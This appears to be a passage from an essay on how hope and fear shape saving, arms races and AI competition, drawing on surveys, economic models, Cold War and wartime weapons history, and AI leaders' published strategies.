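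Change Research measured expectations in a separate survey of 1,741 voters in February 2026. Seventy per cent thought AI would make their lives somewhat or very different within five years. Of those, 43 per cent expected a change for the worse and 25 per cent a change for the better. Voters may therefore prefer strict rules because they expect harm, in which case pessimism about safety would be favouring restraint. To test that, a pollster would have to ask the same people about both their expectations and the rules they prefer. To test hope about sharing, the pollster would also have to ask how well they think their country would do if a rival led.

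### Growing up with growth

Psychologists and economists have studied zero-sum thinking, the belief that one side's gain is another's loss. The anthropologist George Foster described it in rural Mexico in the 1960s as an "image of limited good". This outlook is more general than hope about sharing, but it bears on it. A person who holds this belief will tend to see a large prize gap in any contest, because in their view whatever the winner gets must come from the loser.

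Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*, surveyed about 20,400 Americans between 2020 and 2023. Respondents rated how much they agreed with four statements. One was that if one country makes more money from trade, the other generally makes less. The other three concerned ethnic groups, income classes, and citizens and non-citizens. People who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the rest, so the researchers combined the answers into an index from 0 to 1.

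Respondents also reported how well off their household was compared with others, and how well off earlier generations had been. Those whose families had moved up tended to think in less zero-sum terms. A rise of one step on a five-step income scale between the parents' generation and the respondent's was associated with a zero-sum index about 0.02 lower. The association was about the same size for a one-step rise between the grandparents and the parents, or between the great-grandparents and the grandparents.

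Chinoy and colleagues found that upward mobility was still associated with less zero-sum thinking when they repeated the analysis using the family's occupations instead of remembered income. They ran this check because people who think in positive-sum terms might remember their family as having risen more than it did. They also used the World Values Survey, an international poll, to compare about 91,000 people who had grown up in different countries and decades. Those whose country's economy grew faster during their first 20 years were less zero-sum as adults. This is better evidence about the direction of causation, because a child's outlook can't speed up a national economy.

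The association is small, however. Five extra percentage points of growth a year throughout childhood, enough to make a country more than two and a half times richer than it would be with no growth, was associated with a zero-sum thinking index about 0.02 lower. These people had lived through growth, whereas people who hope for abundance from AI have not yet experienced it. If people's outlook still reflects their great-grandparents' fortunes, a forecast may do little to change it quickly. Chinoy and colleagues expect zero-sum thinking to outlast the conditions that produced it.

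It is also doubtful that zero-sum thinking makes people want to win the AI race. Younger Americans, Democrats and people with less education are on average more zero-sum in their thinking, but in Pew's survey they cared less about leading in AI. Only 26 per cent of adults under 30 considered it extremely or very important, compared with 56 per cent of those aged 65 or over. Patriotism or views of AI could outweigh zero-sum thinking in these groups, and no survey here measured both zero-sum thinking and support for leading in AI in the same people. Zero-sum thinkers in the American survey wanted tighter immigration rules but also more redistribution from rich to poor, so some might respond to a technology race by demanding a share of the gains, whoever wins.

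### Saving when the world might end

The best measurement of how a belief about the long-run future changes a costly choice comes from the Cold War. The economist Joel Slemrod suspected that Americans saved less when they feared nuclear war, because saving means giving up something now for a future that might not arrive. At 5 per cent a year after inflation, a dollar saved for ten years becomes $1.63. If a household sees an even chance that war will make its savings worthless before then, the dollar is worth 81 cents on average, and spending it now looks sensible.

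In *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War*, Slemrod (1982) found that the threat had a large effect on private saving in the United States, but did not consider the tests conclusive. The published version, *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986), added measures of the perceived threat to a standard statistical model of saving. One measure was based on the Doomsday Clock, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*' estimate of how close the world is to catastrophe. Because this approach follows a single country over time, anything else that rose and fell with the threat, such as military spending, could also have affected saving.

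*Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* (Slemrod, 1990) compared nineteen rich countries in 1981–84. Private saving was lower where more people believed a world war was likely, even after accounting for other known causes of saving. A 10 per cent increase in the share of people who believed this was associated with an estimated fall of 4.1 percentage points in the saving rate. That is a very large effect to infer from nineteen countries, which also differ in their pensions, banks and habits.

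Russett and Slemrod (1992), in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, compared individuals' fear of nuclear war with their saving. At the end of 1983, 52 per cent of Americans put the chance of a world war within ten years at one half or more, but by 1989 only 29 per cent did. In telephone surveys in April and October 1990, people who were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be saving, and their plans for future saving were lower relative to what they already saved. These links remained after controlling for many demographic, economic and psychological differences, so a generally gloomy temperament is a less likely explanation.

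Causation could still run the other way, since someone living off savings after losing a job may become more fearful in general. But the three kinds of data have different weaknesses and point in the same direction, which makes it fairly plausible that expecting a longer future leads people to give up more for it.

That kind of patience matters in the repeated game between two laboratories. Suppose each round lasts ten years and both laboratories give the next round a weight of 0.9. Cooperating is then worthwhile for each if it is at least 11 per cent confident that the other will cooperate conditionally. If there is also a 50 per cent chance that war ends the game before the next round, the weight falls to 0.45 and the required confidence rises to 76 per cent.

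Household saving, though, doesn't involve competing with a rival. A family's savings don't threaten its neighbours, and its patience doesn't show whether it cares about outdoing them. A patient government might invest in a treaty that will take decades to produce benefits, but it might equally invest in a shipyard or a computing cluster. The nuclear studies therefore support the idea that beliefs about the future affect costly choices, but they don't show that those choices become less competitive.

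### Saving for a world of advanced AI

Transformative AI, meaning AI that would greatly change living standards or threaten human survival, complicates the link between hope and saving because economic theory predicts that both hope and fear about it would weaken the reason to save. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) explains that saving matters less to people who expect either complete abundance or human extinction. Lenders would then demand more interest to postpone their spending, so long-term rates should rise.

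In Axios' *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates* (2026), Austan Goolsbee of the US Federal Reserve worries about people spending now because they expect AI to make them richer. If enough people did so, inflation could rise and the central bank might have to raise interest rates.

That assumes people expect a share of the gains. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, modelled what happens if they have to compete for it. In the model, AI takes over all human work at some uncertain date, and productivity then grows by 30 per cent a year. The wages people used to earn go to whoever controls the AI labour. Each household's share depends on its wealth when the technology arrives:

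household's share ∝ (its wealth ÷ average wealth)^λ

At λ = 0 everyone gets the same amount of AI labour. At λ = 1 a household with 10 per cent more wealth than the rest gets 10 per cent more, and at λ = 4 it gets 46 per cent more. Maresca took the arrival dates from two sets of forecasts, one by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and one from the forecasting site Metaculus. The model gives these one-year interest rates at the start:

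| How households share AI labour | Cotra's dates | Metaculus dates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equally (λ = 0) | 3.05% | 3.07% |
| In proportion to wealth (λ = 1) | 9.85% | 16.34% |
| Mostly to the wealthiest (λ = 4) | 10.87% | 18.51% |

The technology and the growth it brings are the same in all three rows. With equal shares, households save less, and for the first 5 to 12 years they consume more than the economy produces. With shares in proportion to wealth, they start by saving about 80 per cent of output. Interest rates rise despite this saving because owning capital secures a claim on AI labour and lending money doesn't, so lenders want compensation for giving up that claim.

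This is a prisoner's dilemma. Every household saves to increase its share, but because they all do it, nobody's share changes and everyone consumes less. Expecting abundance increases economic competition here, unless people also expect an equal share. Most of the rise in rates comes from the first step away from equality, so a modest advantage for the wealthy is enough to set off this competition.

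Maresca concedes that a saving rate of 80 per cent is extreme and that real households would face limits the model omits. The model assumes that all households start with the same wealth and beliefs, and that the amount of AI labour is fixed, which makes competition for it zero-sum. It also takes the technology's arrival date as given. Maresca notes that this date probably depends partly on private investment in research, so a rush to own AI companies could also bring the technology sooner.

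A second model by Maresca reaches the opposite conclusion about interest rates. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), safe interest rates fall almost to zero even as growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent. The Breakdown newsletter's *AI could send interest rates higher* quotes the explanation that workers who depend on their wages and can't invest in risky assets put all they can into safe ones to protect their purchasing power. Maresca says the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities". In both papers, people expect a boom and save more because they fear being left out of it.

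Bond markets offer some evidence on how investors react to new AI models. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined US government bonds around 30 release dates of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term interest rates fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around the 17 releases for which forecasters on Metaculus moved their expected date for general AI closer, either after the release or shortly before it.

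Simple theory had predicted that rates would rise. Investors may have come to expect slower growth in consumption, or to think extinction or unlimited plenty less likely. Or they may have expected faster growth, with the gains going to wealthy people, who save a lot. Good news about AI might also make the government's debts look safer. Andrews and Farboodi say they can't distinguish between these explanations with their data. They also report a follow-up study that found that rates fell after releases of closed models but rose after releases of open-weight ones, which anyone can download. Wider access might have given investors more hope of sharing in the gains, but a greater fear of catastrophe could also have raised rates.

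Unlike opinion polls, bond prices reflect large sums of money. But they combine the beliefs of everyone who trades bonds, and the few people who decide how fast an AI laboratory or a weapons programme moves have almost no effect on that average.

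## Historical cases of hope and fear in weapons and technology

Letters, cabinet minutes and declassified intelligence reports show what a few powerful people believed when they decided what to build. Each case below raises four questions: what the decision-makers believed, on what evidence, what they chose to develop, and what would probably have happened if they had believed something else. Documents can often provide enough evidence to answer the first three, but any answer to the fourth is partly a guess.

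### The race against a German bomb

Fear of a German atomic bomb was the original reason for building an American one. Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, dates the peak of that fear to mid-1942. That June, the physicist Arthur Compton warned that German bombs could be falling on the United States in 1943, a year before American ones would be ready. Compton had seen no intelligence on German work and assumed that German physicists knew as much as American ones. The assumption was prudent and turned out to be right, but it also supported the faster American programme he wanted.

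German scientists knew a bomb was possible, but they thought it would take an immense effort for which Germany lacked the resources, and that nobody else was likely to succeed either. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942, after his advisers estimated that a bomb would take three to four years. Germany thus gave up the race in the same month that Compton wrote his warning.

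The Allies learned only gradually that Germany was not close to building an atomic bomb. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress. The British had a spy in Germany, could easily follow the movements of its leading physicist, Werner Heisenberg, and saw no sign of the industrial effort a bomb would need. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, agreed in January 1944 that a German bomb was unlikely, but refused to treat the matter as settled until every contrary report had been explained away. In February, Secretary of War Henry Stimson told members of Congress that the country was probably in a race. By June he was describing the race in the past tense. In November an Allied scientific mission captured German documents in Strasbourg. Its scientific head later wrote, in a passage quoted in the U.S. Army's *Alsos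 Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*, that they proved Germany had no atomic weapons. Groves apparently kept some doubts until the following spring.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, was the only scientist to leave Los Alamos when the German threat disappeared. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a memoir written about 40 years later, he recalls asking colleagues why they stayed. Most often they said they wanted to find out whether the calculations were right. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that these groups together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work. The security service forbade him to discuss his reasons for leaving, so he told people he was worried about his wife in Poland, and his colleagues never heard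 him argue that the race was over.

The project had acquired other purposes by then. Makhijani (1995) argues in *“Always” the target?* that military planners were already considering targets in the Pacific while the scientists were still racing to build the bomb before Germany. Rotblat recalled Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Correcting the belief that had started the project did almost nothing to stop it, because the people who could stop it no longer needed that belief to justify continuing.

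The scientists of 1942 probably did not exaggerate how much worse it would be to lose the race for the bomb than to win it. A world in which only Hitler had the bomb would have been about as bad as they feared, and it would have been absurd to hope that he would share the gains. They were wrong about how close Germany was to building one. The Bulletin essay accepts that they were right to press ahead given what they knew, but argues that better intelligence could have delayed nuclear weapons and released resources worth 0.4 per cent of American GDP in 1944. It would also have left the Soviet Union with no American secrets to steal. Some delay seems likely, but nobody can say how long, since physicists in several countries already knew how to split the atom.

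### The missile gap

In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). The evidence was real but thin. The Soviet Union announced a successful ICBM test in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October. In February 1959 its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, claimed that it had begun mass-producing ICBMs. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA history by Bird and Bird, describes how the agency's analysts accepted that claim as fact a few months later. The United States had meanwhile started or accelerated about a dozen programmes for striking the Soviet Union.

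American intelligence agencies set out their forecasts in the National Intelligence Estimate *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, prepared for 1959. They revised the numbers in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) and again in *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963), after satellites had photographed much of the country:

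| Soviet ICBMs ready on launchers | Majority forecast for 1959 | Air Force forecast | Later estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 10–25 (September 1961) |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 105–120 (October 1963) |

Even the estimate of 10 to 25 was probably too high. By 1963 the agencies believed that the Soviet Union had deployed its cumbersome first ICBM on only four launchers, all at one site. The United States had about forty operational ICBMs in 1961, so the gap was in America's favour.

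Estimates of Soviet missile numbers followed the interests of the people who made them. In 1960 the Army and Navy expected about 50 missiles by mid-1961, while the Air Force, which stood to gain most from a large missile threat, expected about 200. In September 1961 the Air Force still estimated about 50, when the other agencies had lowered their estimates to 25 or fewer.

The agencies also disagreed about how much advantage a lead would give, which is closer to a dispute about the prize gap. Most thought even 400 to 500 missiles in 1961 would not give the Soviet Union "decisive military superiority", because American bombers already in the air, submarines, aircraft carriers and some protected missiles could still retaliate. The Air Force thought Soviet leaders were aiming for that superiority. Someone who accepted the majority view could believe in the missile gap and still see little reason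 to panic.

Hope for arms control helped prolong the mistake. Bird and Bird report that President Eisenhower stopped spy flights over the Soviet Union for sixteen months at the height of the controversy, partly because the Soviet government objected to them and some officials wanted to negotiate arms control. The flights were one of the few ways to check the alarming numbers. The first fully successful reconnaissance satellite, which flew in August 1960, produced more usable photographs than all 24 flights combined.

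Without the scare, the United States would probably still have built ICBMs, though perhaps fewer and later. The 1959 estimate warned that once the United States built the protected missile sites it was planning, Soviet planners would need many more missiles to threaten them. By 1970 the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States. The American build-up may have contributed to this, as in Merton's example of two nations responding to each other's moves, but the agencies believed that Soviet leaders had wanted several hundred missiles anyway.

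### Bohr's hope for an open world

Hope can encourage people to build a weapon too. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who first came to Los Alamos at the end of 1943, thought the bomb was so dangerous that it would force nations to be open with one another. He reasoned that secrecy would make every country fear its neighbours were building one, so governments would have to accept inspection and share their knowledge. No government had ever behaved this way, so Bohr argued from what governments would need. In 1944 he urged Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill to approach the Soviet Union before the bomb was finished. They rejected the idea and agreed to have Bohr investigated.

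The scientists were more receptive. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, later recalled that Bohr had made the work seem hopeful when many had misgivings. People could finish the bomb with a clearer conscience if it was going to end war between great powers. But Bohr also sometimes talked with Rotblat about the arms race he feared between East and West, and Rotblat says these talks added to his doubts about the purpose of the project. Bohr's listeners could be reassured by what he thought governments should do, or alarmed by what he expected to happen if they didn't.

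The Americans would almost certainly have built the bomb without Bohr's hope. It mainly affected how some of the builders felt about their work, and perhaps how readily they put off thinking about how to control the bomb. These effects are hard to measure because most of the testimony comes from people looking back after Hiroshima.

### Britain's Ten Year Rule

In August 1919 the British cabinet told the armed services to plan their budgets on the assumption that the British Empire would not fight a great war for ten years. There was good evidence for this, since Germany had just been defeated, Britain was deep in debt, and no other great power seemed ready for a major war. In 1928, at the urging of Winston Churchill, then finance minister, the cabinet made the ten years start afresh each day, so the assumption would continue until somebody challenged it. The government dropped the rule in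 1932, after Japan attacked China.

British military spending fell from £766 million in 1919–20 to £189 million two years later, and to £102 million in 1932. The rule had far less effect than these figures suggest. About 87 per cent of the fall came in the first two years, when Britain was sending home its First World War soldiers and would have cut spending under almost any assumption. Prices also fell by roughly a third during the 1920s and early 1930s, so the later cuts were smaller in real terms.

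Critics blame the Ten Year Rule for leaving Britain weak in the 1930s. Shipyards and arms factories closed for lack of orders, and money alone could not quickly bring back their skilled workers. But the historian John Ferris argues that the rule had little influence on the services' policies in its first years. When the cabinet abandoned the rule in 1932, it warned that the economic crisis still limited spending, and serious rearmament began only in the middle of the decade. Without the rule, the Treasury would probably have found other grounds for many of the same cuts.

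The Ten Year Rule's forecast of no major war within a decade was correct until September 1929 and wrong every day after that, since Britain went to war in September 1939. Nobody could have known this in 1929. The serious mistake was making the forecast renew automatically, because officials then had to prove that danger was coming before they could prepare for it. Groves required the opposite in 1944, proof that there was no danger. Each standard allowed the people using it to carry on for years after the evidence had begun to change.

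### Gorbachev and the missiles in Europe

Mikhail Gorbachev became leader of the Soviet Union in 1985 and promoted what he called "new thinking". He argued that nobody could win a nuclear war, that no country could be safe while its rivals felt threatened, and that interests shared by all humanity came before class struggle. He stopped Soviet nuclear tests for about a year and a half, although the United States continued its own. In February 1987 he dropped his demand that any deal on medium-range missiles include limits on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a defense against nuclear missiles.

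The two leaders signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty that December. It banned all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and inspectors from each side had visited the other's bases.

The political scientists Robert English and Matthew Evangelista attribute much of the change in Soviet policy to ideas. English traces Gorbachev's "new thinking" to Soviet intellectuals who had spent decades learning about the West. Evangelista traces it to contacts between Soviet and foreign scientists, including the Pugwash conferences that Rotblat helped to found. Earlier Soviet leaders had also faced a slowing economy, and they responded by building more missiles. On this account, a different leader in 1985 might have kept building them for years.

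Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth, also political scientists, reply that the economic pressure had become much worse. The Soviet economy was stagnating under the burden of a large military and expensive allies, and the West was moving ahead in technology. They point out that many Soviet conservatives who disliked the new ideas also accepted the need to cut back. On their account, decline would have pushed almost any leader towards retreat, and new thinking was partly a way of explaining the retreat.

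Economic decline is a good explanation for why the Soviet Union looked for savings, but INF missiles were a small part of its military spending, and a leader who wanted only to save money need not have accepted such unequal reductions or foreign inspectors. New thinking explains those choices better. But new thinking would probably have had much less effect in a booming economy, and one leader's career is not enough evidence to separate the two causes. The test moratorium also shows that a hopeful country can show restraint for a long time without persuading its rival to follow. The INF treaty succeeded where the moratorium had failed because each side gave something up and could check what the other was doing.

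### Biological weapons without inspectors

Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 and ordered the destruction of the American stockpile. His advisers believed that the country's nuclear weapons already deterred attack, that biological weapons were unreliable on the battlefield, and that further research might help poorer states acquire a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The United States could therefore survive being cheated, in Jervis's terms, so it could give up biological weapons without trusting the Soviet Union.

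The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, relied more on trust. Its members promised never to develop or stockpile biological weapons, but the treaty provided no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed, then secretly expanded its programme under a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and Russia did not admit to the programme until 1992.

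Ken Alibek, who had helped run the programme before moving to the United States, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement and assumed the Americans were cheating too. American restraint was genuine and public, but it failed at the third link in the chain, the rival's response, because the Soviet scientists had no way to verify it.

The Soviet Union might never have agreed to a Biological Weapons Convention with inspections, and without any treaty its programme would probably have continued. The convention may still have discouraged other countries. Soviet cheating on it was much less harmful to the United States than cheating on nuclear missiles would have been, because the American decision to give up biological weapons had never relied on Soviet honesty. A country that had given up its main means of defence because it trusted the same promise would have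 been in far greater danger.

### A forecast for making computer chips

Some forecasts help competitors move faster together. In 1965 Gordon Moore, an engineer who later co-founded Intel, used only a few years of data to predict that the number of components on a computer chip would keep doubling every year for a decade. In 1975 he revised his forecast to a doubling about every two years, and the industry roughly kept to that pace for decades.

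Gordon Moore came to call Moore's law a self-fulfilling prophecy. Chipmakers depended on separate companies for lenses, chemicals and machines, and a better machine was of little use if the rest of the factory wasn't ready for it. From the early 1990s, American firms published shared roadmaps that listed what each generation of chips would need and by when. Foreign firms joined later in the decade. A supplier could then invest in a machine years ahead because it expected chipmakers to want it, and chipmakers could plan on having it. A firm that fell behind had a strong reason to hurry because it expected its competitors to keep to the schedule.

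Moore's prediction is one of the clearest examples of hope about what others will do becoming true, and it sped up chip development. The firms all gained from agreeing on a timetable, much like the players in the effort games, and they could see each other's products. By contrast, a firm could have profited by breaking an agreement to slow down. Belief alone could not make the chips possible. As components approached the size of a few dozen atoms, progress became slower and more expensive, and the industry ended the international roadmap in 2016. Without Moore's prediction, engineers would still have had strong commercial reasons to shrink components, but they would probably have coordinated less.

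Merton's warning about judging self-fulfilling forecasts also applies to Moore's law. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists the same problem among the limitations of methods for predicting AGI.

### Why armed forces expect too much of new weapons

Military organisations also hope that a new weapon will work as promised and give its owner a lasting lead. This makes racing look more attractive, because the prize seems larger or easier to win. Lin (2026) argues in *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* that the American armed forces are often too hopeful about what new technologies will do in the next few years. In 1966 the Secretary of the Army told Congress that engineers had solved all the major problems of missile defence. The Army opened one site in 1975 and closed it within months. The Navy spent about $500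 million over fifteen years on a gun that fired projectiles with electromagnets, then cancelled it in 2021 because of faults including a barrel that wore out too quickly.

Lin's best example of a misjudged race is the MIRV, a missile that carries several warheads and can send each to a different target. American officials introduced it in the early 1970s, believing the Soviet Union could not match it for a generation. Soviet engineers soon built larger MIRVs that could carry more warheads. Either side could then destroy the other's land-based missiles using only some of its own, so each had more reason to fire first in a crisis. Lin calls the American mistake the "fallacy of the last move", the belief that an opponent will have no answer to the latest weapon.

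Several pressures encourage this kind of mistake. People accept claims they like on weaker evidence than claims they don't. Soldiers admire a can-do attitude, and the managers of one failed Army programme, which cost at least $19 billion, felt they had to stay positive to keep their staff motivated. Managers also compete for money, so even those with doubts may promise success. Lin points out that outsiders usually cannot tell whether such promises are sincere. The problem is worse when a country has taken on more commitments than it can pay for, because a wonder weapon then seems like a cheap way to meet them.

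Lin cites the saying that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run, and he doesn't conclude that new weapons are useless. In 1977, government auditors criticised the satellite navigation system GPS because the armed forces had not formally established a need for it. Those forces now worry about depending on it too much. Lin doesn't measure how often optimism is wrong. He chose his main examples partly for their present interest, and some of the enthusiasm he quotes comes from arms manufacturers and market researchers, who may have been trying more to sell products than to make accurate predictions.

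### The danger of choosing famous cases

People remember the missile gap because the alarm was false, so it is a natural example for authors who want to warn against racing. The Soviet atomic bomb could support the opposite argument. Houghton notes that American experts expected it in 1953 at the earliest, but the Soviet Union tested one almost four years sooner. The U.S. government had overestimated Germany's atomic program and then underestimated the Soviet one.

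Errors in both directions can occur in a single document. In September 1961, the intelligence agencies cut their count of Soviet ICBMs but also found that Soviet planners apparently wanted more medium-range missiles than the agencies had supposed. They estimated that 250 to 300 medium-range launchers already existed, most within reach of Western Europe. Someone in Bonn or Paris could therefore reasonably disagree with anyone in Washington who concluded that the Soviet threat had been exaggerated.

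Decisions not to build a weapon are also harder to find in the historical record than decisions to build one. A government that considers a weapon and quietly abandons the idea leaves no test explosion and perhaps only a few pages of minutes as evidence. Nobody knows how many such decisions there have been, or how many of them came from hope. Well-known cases can show that beliefs sometimes affect decisions, and how, but not how often.

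### Two centuries of competition and technology

Large samples reduce this problem because researchers include every case for which they have data. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad examined how quickly nearly 160 countries adopted twenty important technologies, such as railways, telephones and tractors, between 1820 and 2008. They asked whether governments accept new technology faster when competition between states is stronger, which partly tests Dafoe's theory of competitive selection.

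In their explanation, new technologies threaten established domestic firms, which press the government to block them, while consumers want them. The government also fears losing a dispute with another state, and better technology makes that less likely. If power is spread fairly evenly among states, more disputes are between near equals, and technology may decide the result. Governments then have more reason to resist the established firms, and even those firms have something to gain from a stronger country.

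Milner and Solstad measured how far power was concentrated in a few states, using each state's share of the world's population, city population, soldiers, military spending, iron and steel, and energy use. For n states, the formula is

concentration = √[(sum of the squared shares − 1/n) ÷ (1 − 1/n)]

Concentration is 0 if all states are equally strong and 1 if one state has all the power. With four states, one holding 70 per cent of the power and the others 10 per cent each, the squared shares add up to 0.52 and the concentration is 0.6. In the real data it ranged from 0.22 to 0.42.

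When the concentration of power fell from 0.28 to 0.24, a typical change, the expected growth in use of a technology rose from about 4.3 to 5.6 per cent a year. Typical changes in democracy or the presence of war made less difference. The effect was about 20 per cent stronger when Milner and Solstad excluded televisions and cash machines, which are of little help in a conflict. It remained when they left steel and energy out of the measure of power, which matters because a country's use of both partly reflects the technology it has already adopted.

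For more than 25 years, Sweden's parliament refused to pay for railways, and opponents even suggested that trains would spread cholera. After the Crimean War began in 1853, Johan August Gripenstedt, later the finance minister, compared railways to fortifications, and parliament soon agreed to large public investments. By the early 1870s Sweden was spending almost 15 per cent of government revenue on building them. People had known for decades that railways could move troops, so the new element was the sense of danger. The railways were also useful in peacetime because they cut the cost of moving freight by more than half, so a government that reacts to competition is not necessarily overvaluing it.

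In the data, concentration usually changed before technology adoption did, and the reverse pattern did not appear. This is consistent with competition causing adoption, but does not prove it. The study has 80,000 observations, but they cover one world over 188 years, and power shifts slowly, so there are far fewer independent changes than observations. Concentration alone accounts for about 40 per cent of the year-to-year variation in the worldwide pace of adoption, so other influences could explain much of the rest. Milner and Solstad did not measure what leaders believed, so it is unclear whether hope is one of those influences.

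Dafoe's theory also concerns what happens to states that refuse a technology, but Milner and Solstad did not test whether such states lost territory, wealth or independence. They studied the adoption of twenty existing technologies and found no link between the concentration of power and how quickly people invented them. Competition between states seems to make governments adopt technologies such as railways sooner, but this is only weak evidence that it makes them develop dangerous new technologies sooner.

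## What AI developers and governments have said and done

Unlike most of the leaders in Milner and Solstad's data, the heads of AI companies have published their beliefs about the future at length, so anyone can compare what they expect with what they build, promise and lobby for.

### Hope joined to a drive to lead

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he described AI that would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and could run as millions of copies at once. He hoped that five to ten years after such AI arrived, poor countries could be healthier than rich ones are now. In a "dream scenario", their economies would also grow by 20 per cent a year. He wanted a picture of the future that would "rally people to rise above their squabbles".

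In the same essay, Amodei proposes an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, scale up quickly and keep chips away from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of the benefits to countries that supported it. Eventually even its worst adversaries would do better by giving up the competition. Amodei hopes this could lead to an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently in the position they held when the Soviet Union collapsed.

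These two halves are consistent because Amodei expects AI to favour health and prosperity almost by its nature, but sees no strong reason why it should favour peace or democracy. He therefore considers defeat by an authoritarian state "too terrible to contemplate", however rich the world becomes. He hopes the winner will share AI's benefits, but only with countries that accept its terms. That offer narrows the gap between winning and losing for a Chinese official who cares most about living standards, but not for one who cares most about independence, since the loser would still face a much stronger army.

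In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would carry on and nobody could make them stop. But he argued that denying them chips could delay them for a few years, and that democracies could use that time to build AI more carefully. With a two-year lead, for instance, democracies could use one year for extra testing and still finish a year ahead. Companies inside the democracies would also have to stop racing each other, so Amodei wants common rules for them.

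That plan is in tension with Amodei's account of the value of a lead. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. If that comparison is right, each month used to proceed more carefully gives up some military superiority, and a government that values its lead that highly may not want to give any of it up.

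In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark called the strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to America's own security interests. His main reason is that companies are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so the coalition would be racing to build something it could not use.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has promised abundance since at least 2021. In an essay that year, *Moore's Law for Everything*, he proposed taxing large companies and private land at 2.5 per cent of their value a year and giving the proceeds to citizens. He estimated that within a decade every American adult could receive about $13,500 a year. Only Americans would receive the money, so the proposal would do little to reassure a foreign rival. In *The Intelligence Age* (2024), Altman argued that without enough chips and energy, AI would become scarce and people would fight wars over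 it, so for him the hope of sharing AI is a reason to build faster.

*The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) describes AI companies moving over about two years from talk of benefiting all humanity to talk of beating China. In July 2024, for example, Altman warned in the *Washington Post* about what would happen if China took the lead, and called for large investments in infrastructure. But *The Intelligence Age* appeared two months later. And according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which cites the *New Yorker*, Altman had already told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Altman seems to have used both messages all along, bringing up China when he wanted the government's help.

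### Fear with much the same plan

Aschenbrenner's outlook is darker than Amodei's. In *Situational Awareness* he wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake" and called for a trillion-dollar build-up of computing power and energy. But his recommendations overlap heavily with Amodei's. Both want the United States and its allies to get well ahead, keep the key technology from China, and use part of the lead for safety. Both would then offer to share the peaceful benefits with countries that stop competing, and they compare this offer to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology.

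Amodei and Aschenbrenner both expect that China will not hold back. That belief helps predict the policies in their essays, but whether an essay is hopeful or frightening in tone does not. They are only two people, though, and both used to work at OpenAI, so they may have learned to see the race in the same way.

Aschenbrenner also set up an investment fund shortly after publishing his report. According to Transformer, it now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly invested in energy, chips and data centres. Someone who sincerely expected a huge build-up would make the same investments, so they aren't evidence of bad faith, but he now gains financially if governments and companies take his advice.

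### Hope as a reason to build something else

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is also an optimist about technology, but wants to change which technologies come first. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he proposed "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, speeding up inventions that help people protect themselves. His examples include better protection against pandemics, more secure software and tools for checking whether information is true. He argued that freedom survives more easily where defence is easier than attack, as in the Swiss mountains.

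Defensive acceleration would narrow the prize gap even if the winner is not generous. A country that comes second in AI has less to fear if its hospitals can stop an engineered virus and its computers are hard to break into. The research programme aims to create a strong defensive advantage, which is Assadi's third condition for ending competitive pressure.

Amodei argues that defences against powerful AI will require comparably powerful AI. Drones can counter drones, for example, but the side with the better AI will design and build better ones. If he is right, defenders also have to race to build powerful AI. In a 2025 follow-up essay, Buterin accepted that defensive tools might not be enough. As a fallback, he wanted governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment.

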